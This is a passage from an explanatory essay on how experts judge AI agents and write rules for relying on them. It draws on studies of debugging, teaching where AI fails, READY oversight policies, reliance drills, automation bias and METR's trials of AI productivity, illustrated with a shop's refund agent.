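Nobody has shown that AAR/AI helps people write better rules for relying on an agent or follow them. In Study One, the students said whether they would let the agent decide, but the researchers did not measure whether the students' answers were right. Study Two left those questions out. The controlled experiment measured only fault-finding, so it can't show whether the players would have relied on the agent for the right decisions afterwards.

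Finding more of an agent's faults could make people worse at judging when to rely on it. A player who has just found several errors in the agent's predictions may decide to override it everywhere, including where those errors make no difference.

The closest test is *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), a study from Delft University of Technology. The researchers expected that people who debugged an AI system would learn when to rely on it. They asked 234 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. The workers first judged each review without the AI, then saw its verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 80% of the time.

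Everyone judged ten reviews this way. Three of the four groups then debugged the AI on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the verdict was right and received feedback after each review. The fourth group judged the eight reviews as ordinary tasks, without feedback. Finally, everyone judged another ten.

| Groups that debugged the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 67% | 63% |
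| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Debugging did not lead to more appropriate reliance. People rejected more good advice and became no better at resisting bad advice. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, one of which had not debugged anything. The study therefore doesn't establish that debugging did harm.

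He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early gave people a bad first impression. Reliance fell most clearly in the group that saw the AI's worst cases first, although the order had no statistically significant effect. They also think that participants overestimated themselves. On average, participants believed that their own final answers had been right on 6.6 of the first ten reviews and the AI on 5.8, when the AI had been right on eight.

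Debugging could plausibly have given participants a bad impression of the AI, because the researchers had deliberately made it wrong on half of the debugging cases, compared with a fifth of the others. But participants already had a low opinion of the AI beforehand, and across all four groups their average estimate of its score hardly changed afterwards. If debugging did reduce reliance, it may have done so in some other way, and He and colleagues also suggest that it may have made the highlights seem less convincing.

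The study differs from AAR/AI in its participants and its task. The participants were not experts, and spotting fake reviews is hard for most people. They corrected individual explanations, but nobody asked them to say when the AI could be trusted. Still, an AAR/AI session that concentrates on suspicious decisions gives the assessor a similarly unrepresentative sample. The facilitator could reduce the risk that this sample misleads the assessor by explaining how the decisions were chosen and what share of all decisions the agent gets right, if anyone has measured it.

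### Teaching people where an AI fails

Other researchers have skipped the search for faults and taught people the conditions directly. Mozannar and colleagues gave each condition its own lesson. The learner tried an example with the AI's help and found out whether each was right. The learner then saw a description of the group the example belonged to, the accuracy of people and of the AI in that group, more examples, and advice to use or ignore the AI. At the end, learners repeated the lessons they got wrong.

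The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some participants had no lessons but saw the relevant advice on the screen as they worked.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
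| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, advice on the screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons helped significantly with traffic lights, where the person and the AI together became more accurate than either alone, but they made no difference on the questions. Showing the advice on the screen didn't help significantly on either task, and it may have made people less accurate on the questions. A shop that only displays its reliance rule beside each refund might therefore see little improvement.

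Mozannar and colleagues think that GPT-3.5's explanations already gave people useful warnings, since some included a statement that the question could not be answered. Stringham and colleagues looked for other causes and tested the software that writes the descriptions against known weaknesses of several models. Its average score was never higher than 3.25 out of 5, so some of the lessons may have been inaccurate. They also point out that a person can correctly decide to ignore the AI and still not know the answer. This was a serious problem here, because people on their own got barely half of the questions right.

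They therefore repeated the question study, this time measuring whether people could tell when to use the AI. Before and after the lessons, 20 people from the researchers' own network said whether they would use it for each of 20 questions. Eighteen improved, and the average effect was large (d = 0.88). But everyone saw the same questions twice, and no comparison group repeated them without the lessons. The study also measured whether people said they would use the AI, not whether they actually relied on it.

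The results varied greatly by subject. The share of correct judgements rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. People seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. Before anyone uses the rule, a refund specialist could check for this problem by giving a colleague 20 orders and asking which condition each falls under. If the colleague puts orders with ordinary delivery notes under "duty in a note", the wording needs work.

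These studies are more encouraging than the one from Delft, at least for people who can do the task themselves. A refund specialist can work out the right amount without the agent, whereas many of the people answering questions could only guess.

### Testing a rule before using it

The specialist's rule would leave 34 of the 1,000 test refunds wrong, an apparent reliability of 96.6%. The specialist chose the rule's conditions after seeing those cases, so some conditions may fit them by chance, and a fairer estimate requires testing the rule on new cases.

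*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning findings into a rule for relying on an agent. The method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), comes from Scale AI. It looks for the cheapest policy of human oversight that reaches a chosen level of reliability, then tests that policy on cases that were not used to choose it.

The researchers tried READY on a medical task. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. The policy accepts answers above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

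R = ca + (1 − c)h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right.

Sixteen agents each answered 750 questions. For each agent, the researchers used half of the cases to find the confidence level that would require the least review, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for luck. They then fixed that level and applied it to the other half. The policy passed only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound was at or above the target. With a target of 76%, two agents that were almost equally accurate on their own needed quite different amounts of review:

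| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower bound on that reliability | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was the better indicator of which of its answers were right. About 84% of the answers accepted without review were correct, well above its overall accuracy. But more informative confidence didn't always reduce the amount of review. Of two other agents with equal accuracy, one needed review in 34% of cases, while the one with more informative confidence needed it in 62%. The closest setting available for the latter was much stricter than the target required.

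Fifteen of the 16 agents passed, although Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only because the policy sent every case to a clinician. The agent that failed, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but a lower bound of 72.5%. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies passed with the five-point margin, compared with only 46% without it.

No clinicians reviewed the cases in this test. The researchers instead assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, so no policy could be more than 90% reliable. They calculated that Claude Sonnet 5's policy would still pass if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need them to be right 81% of the time. The 90% assumption may not hold, because each policy sends clinicians the cases on which the agent is least confident, and those may also be hard for people. A target of 76% is also low for medical work.

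With READY, a shop could base the rule on the specialist's conditions instead of the agent's confidence and test it in the same way. Suppose the shop wants 95% of refunds to be right. If it tries the rule on 400 fresh orders and 386 turn out right (96.5%), the lower bound is about 94.6%, so the rule fails. With 1,000 fresh orders and 966 right, the lower bound is about 95.5%, so the rule passes. If the specialist changes the rule after seeing the results, the next test needs new orders.

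The shop can repeat the test once the rule is in use. If only the costs or the target had changed, Chatrath and colleagues would recalculate the policy from existing records. They would run the agent again after any significant change to the agent, its tools or the kinds of cases it handles.

### Testing the people who do the checking

The rule for partial returns depends on staff catching 60% of the agent's errors, but the shop has only assumed that figure. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a way to test it. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly adds a mistake to the AI's output and sees whether the user notices. Companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

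An investigator would first choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, then work out how to stop the drill before it does any harm. Hunter and colleagues describe doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small medical error, and the system would block the email if the doctor tried to send it. Afterwards, the investigator would check for harm, explain the exercise, and at first only warn anyone who had missed the error. In some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, drills would be safe only in a separate training environment.

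Hunter and colleagues report no trial of a reliance drill, but they outline an experiment in which at least 150 medical students would answer questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills. They also acknowledge that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them to use other AI tools that nobody monitors.

The refund shop could use drills to estimate the missing k in the cost formula. If staff caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 60%, but the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%, so the error rate at which a check pays for itself could be from 8% to 18%. Twenty drills would also take one person a long time. At the suggested rate, a doctor who sent 20 AI-drafted emails a day would meet one drill every 50 working days, so the shop would need to combine results from several people or run drills more often.

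Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, so a missed error isn't always over-reliance. In one of their examples, a language model is told to mislead a medical student about the cause of an unusual heart sound. A student who has never learned the right answer would fail the drill, but would probably have got the question wrong without the AI too. The shop could allow for this by asking staff to work out some similar refunds without the agent.

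Drills also count only the errors that people miss, so someone who rejected every refund would pass every drill. The shop should therefore record how often staff overturn correct refunds, because each of those mistakes costs money too and the formula for when to check leaves them out.

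## Where does expert judgement go wrong?

A reliance drill can show how often staff miss an agent's mistakes, but not why they miss them. The specialist who wrote the reliance rule can also misjudge the agent, and an error in the rule affects every order it covers. Some steps of AAR/AI could guard against such errors, but researchers have tested almost none of these steps individually.

### Reading too much into an explanation

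In Study One, several students felt certain that the agent had a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead. One pointed out that the agent had been adding troops in the bottom lane from the beginning. An agent that chooses afresh each round could produce this pattern, because a lead in one lane can make that lane the best place to build again. A person who played this way, however, would probably have a plan.

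A language model's written reasoning may make this error more likely. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning leads people to regard the model as humanlike and more knowledgeable than themselves, and so to defer to it. That deference can be a serious mistake, because models give unreliable accounts of themselves.

In Step 5 of AAR/AI, assessors explain a decision themselves before they see the agent's explanation. The students in Study One still read too much into what they saw. Asking why something happened may even encourage people to imagine that the agent has a plan. A facilitator could instead ask what the agent would do next if it had that plan. A student who thinks the agent wants to destroy the bottom Nexus might predict that it will keep building there even when the top lane is in danger. The next few rounds would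 support or undermine the idea. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps.

### Expecting the agent to be good at the same things as a person

If a colleague can solve university physics problems, we can safely assume they can do basic arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

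For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did change their estimates, they sometimes made mistaken inferences that would have been sensible about a person. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity, which raised people's expectations for a basic arithmetic problem that it then got wrong. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical question.

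To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the estimated probability that it is right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. They rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. An α of 1 suits someone who would use a model that is more likely than not to be right, while an α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

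| Model | Score for someone who needs 50% confidence | Score for someone who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a lot. One likely reason is that people see a better model succeed more often early on, so they expect more of it even on questions it can't answer.

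The reversal is small, though. At 99%, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the figures imply that people would be roughly 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. The researchers calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions and used a trained model to predict people's estimates. The language models are also all old.

A later laboratory experiment, *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), found a related error. Participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf, and on average they overestimated how similar its choices were to human choices.

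People can also generalise too much from a failure. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, the trained model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 32% after a right one. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes experiments from 2015 in which people turned against an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

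At step 6 of AAR/AI, the assessor judges the decision and its category separately. This makes the generalisation explicit but doesn't show whether it is right. There is better evidence that telling people how an AI behaves can help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that such descriptions significantly improved performance on tasks with reviews and birds, but not on one with satellite images. The researchers supplied those descriptions, whereas an AAR/AI assessor has to work them out.

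### Accepting what the agent has already decided

People often accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view, an effect called anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that professionals are also prone to these errors. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

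Passing tests is weak evidence that an agent's code is acceptable. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing code changes that recent agents wrote for a popular benchmark.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 finding that unreliable AI advice can make people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

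In step 3 of AAR/AI, assessors say what should happen before they see the agent's decision. This should reduce anchoring, although nobody has tested the step separately. It won't help if the agent has chosen the evidence. If the refund specialist reads only the agent's summary of the Norwegian customer's order, and the summary leaves out the duty, they may expect a refund of €120, just as the agent did. The facilitator should therefore give the specialist the customer's request and the full order record.

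In daily work, staff who approve refunds don't have to write their own answer before seeing the agent's, as they do in step 3 of the assessment. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. They recommend deliberate pauses in the software, training in how to recognise fatigue, and rotating staff. Their position paper does not test these measures. A shop could try a small version of step 3 by hiding the agent's answer on one order in 20 until the employee has written their own.

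### Misjudging how much the agent helps

Even an expert who understands an agent's weaknesses may be wrong about how much time it saves. This matters when an organisation sets a rule for relying on the agent, because it has to compare the time spent checking the agent's work with the time needed to do the work by hand.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. Economists and machine-learning experts were also far off, having predicted that tasks would take 39% and 38% less time respectively, according to the study's abstract as quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2025)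 considered people's poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

The slowdown is certainly not a current figure. METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: original 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 of the original group | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
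| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some of their tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

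AI tools have improved since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how long the work would take without AI.

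People still seem to overestimate the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the difference is that AI makes it quick to build things of little value, such as an interactive dashboard. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

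*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimated the benefits of AI even on simple tasks. In the 24 tasks studied, they also used AI more often than a separate group had predicted.

AAR/AI has no step for this error. The shop could deal with it by timing the work on 100 refunds, assigned at random so that specialists handle half with the agent and half without it. The times should include correcting mistakes. METR's experience suggests that the shop should assign the refunds before anyone can decide which ones to leave out.

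### Judging a decision by its result

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. They may also judge a decision by its result instead of by what anyone could have known at the time. For example, the student who called a purchase of Banelings "a really good decision" cited the damage to the enemy's Nexus. But battles in Tug of War are partly random, so the same purchase could have failed.

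Suppose Pat's system advises waiting in 200 situations where waiting has a 95% chance of turning out well. About ten will turn out badly. If Pat counts each of these as a failure by the system, Pat may start overriding the best available advice. Pat could also approve a reckless recommendation that happened to do no harm.

AAR/AI assessors write down their predictions before they watch the replay, and Dodge and colleagues designed parts of the process to help people reflect on their earlier thoughts. But one student focused on whether the *agent's* predictions had come true, noting with satisfaction that the enemy had bought two Marines and a Baneling as expected. So a facilitator may need to ask assessors to reread their own predictions before they judge a decision.

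Writing predictions also doesn't make people forget a result they already know. The players in the controlled experiment wrote predictions, but they knew from the start that the agent would lose. None of the AAR/AI studies compared people who knew the result with people who didn't, so it is unknown how much this knowledge affects their judgement. Where possible, the facilitator could hide the result until the assessor has judged the decision. This is easy for refunds, because a specialist can check the amount against the policy without knowing whether the customer complained.

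### What experts notice that scores miss

Experts can still contribute a great deal. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day competition in October 2025 in which 29 teams worked on 17 prediction problems from six industries, such as which patients would return to hospital and which insurance claims were fraudulent. The teams could use any AI tools. Afterwards, the researchers gave the same problems to AI agents working alone.

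The score for each problem depended on rank, from 1 for the best entry down to 0 for no entry. The best team averaged 0.860. The three agents scored 0.510, 0.458 and 0.382, which would have put them between ninth and eleventh place.

Some teams reported that AI agents often suggested complicated ways of processing the data that made the predictions worse. These teams worked out their own hypotheses before having the agent implement them, which resembles the order of steps in AAR/AI. Others chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top-scoring one would do worse on new data. In the healthcare problems, participants compared patients' vital signs with normal ranges, which they could not have learned from the data alone.

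The comparison favoured the teams, however. Luo and colleagues had designed the data so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the field. Each agent had ten minutes per problem, whereas the teams had ten days and up to 100 attempts at each. The agents' underlying models are also no longer the latest. The researchers conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the study had no group of people without AI, so it can't show that the combination outperforms people alone. The account of how the teams succeeded relies partly on the teams' own reports.

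Teams with a person in charge did not always do well, either. The median team scored 0.156, less than any of the three agents, partly because teams scored zero on problems they did not enter.

### How much expertise is enough?

The software maintainers who rejected code that had passed its tests knew their projects well and would have had to live with the results. The AAR/AI participants were gamers, many with modest experience, and lost nothing if they approved a bad purchase. Professionals who must answer for the result may look harder for faults, but they may also reject too many good decisions if their employer would blame them for an accident but not for wasted time. The AAR/AI studies can't show which effect is stronger.

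More experienced players in Study One were more critical of the agent, but the researchers did not check whether their criticisms were right. Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the particular field matters. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. All were about equally good at brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than its experts at carrying out the work.

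Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely on AI too much in areas just outside their own, as when a programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. A specialist in domestic refunds might likewise feel qualified to judge customs duty.

Assessors should at least be able to do the work themselves and recognise a wrong answer. The shop could test this with 20 orders like the ones the agent will handle, some with planted errors. An assessor who misses most of the errors in partial returns should not write the rule for partial returns, however long they have worked there.

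Experts can also lose the skills they need to step in as a system takes over more of their work, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony" of automation in 1983. Under the refund rule in the previous section, the agent would handle 900 of 1,000 orders alone and specialists would work out only 50 from scratch. A new employee might never learn to handle an ordinary refund. The shop could have staff do a few refunds of every kind by hand, which would take some time but keep them able to judge the agent.

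### When assessors disagree

Soldiers in an Army debrief talk through what happened to reach a shared account. This helps a platoon learn, but when several people assess an agent together, the first speaker can influence everyone else. Disagreements stay visible if each person writes down their judgement before the discussion.

High overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose two specialists review the same 100 refunds and each rejects ten. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 82 refunds on average. If they agree on 90, they both rejected only five of the 15 refunds that at least one of them rejected. This share, 33%, is the Jaccard index. Dodge and colleagues used it to check whether pairs of researchers classified students' remarks in the same way. The two researchers in each pair worked separately on a sample of remarks, and the pairs scored between 76% and 82%.

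Independent lists of faults can also help estimate how many faults nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method to count fish. If one specialist finds a faults, another finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = ab / m.

Suppose two specialists review the same system separately. The first finds six faults, the second finds five, and three are the same. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found eight different faults, so about two remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both specialists tend to find the easy faults. If they had talked first and produced the same list of six, the estimate would be six, and nothing would seem to be missing.

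Using more assessors can catch some of the faults that each one misses. The players who used AAR/AI earned about 23% of the available credit. If each assessor had a 23% chance of finding any given fault, two working independently would have a 41% chance of finding it between them, and five would have a 73% chance. Real faults vary in difficulty, so the gain would usually be smaller.

How to resolve a disagreement between two specialists depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about what the agent did, they can look at the payment record. If they disagree about why, they can change the order and run it again. If they have different standards, for instance because one accepts a rounding error of a few cents and the other doesn't, more evidence about the agent won't help, and the shop has to choose a standard.

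Experts probably disagree most often about standards and interpretation. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified AI systems that carry out scientific research, and a second person checked their classifications. The second person agreed with them more about what each system's developers had published than about how autonomous the system was.

### Work the expert can no longer check

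Some agents produce work that is too long, too fast or too difficult for any expert to check unaided. Even the Tug of War agent probably played better than many of the students who assessed it, but they could still notice when it predicted something impossible. Experts can often check parts of a result in the same way.

Mathematics is the best case, because if an agent writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step. The expert then only has to check that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Ding and colleagues rank such programs as the strongest form of checking, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical measurements. They place human judgement near the bottom, along with the opinions of other AI models.

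Most work can't be checked by a proof assistant, so experts have to choose which parts to check. If one of 20 steps is wrong and the expert checks five at random, they have a 25% chance of finding it. Starting with the steps the conclusion depends on most is usually better.

Experts can also wait and judge a system by its results. Pat may not understand how a system predicts falls, but can record its warnings for several months and count how many were right. This takes time, and it is no use if the first mistake could be fatal. The results also need careful measurement. Researchers reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory, had made dozens of new materials, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

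A third possibility is to use another tool to check the agent. If one tool misses 10% of the agent's errors, adding a second that also misses 10% could reduce the share that gets through to 1%, provided the two tools' misses are unrelated. If both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Two language models may well miss the same errors because they learned from similar text. A model that checks its own work is an even weaker safeguard. The ChemCrow paper, which describes a chemistry agent based on GPT-4, reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell its correct results from its flawed ones.

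All of these checks are easier if the developer keeps good records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them. Only 38% came with the traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable) that an outsider would need to reproduce a result. An expert choosing between two agents of similar ability should prefer the one whose runs others can repeat.

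An expert who can't check the important parts, can't wait for the outcome and can't find an independent tool has no good basis for letting the agent act alone. The reliance rule can still allow the agent to do things that are easy to undo, such as drafting a refund without sending it.
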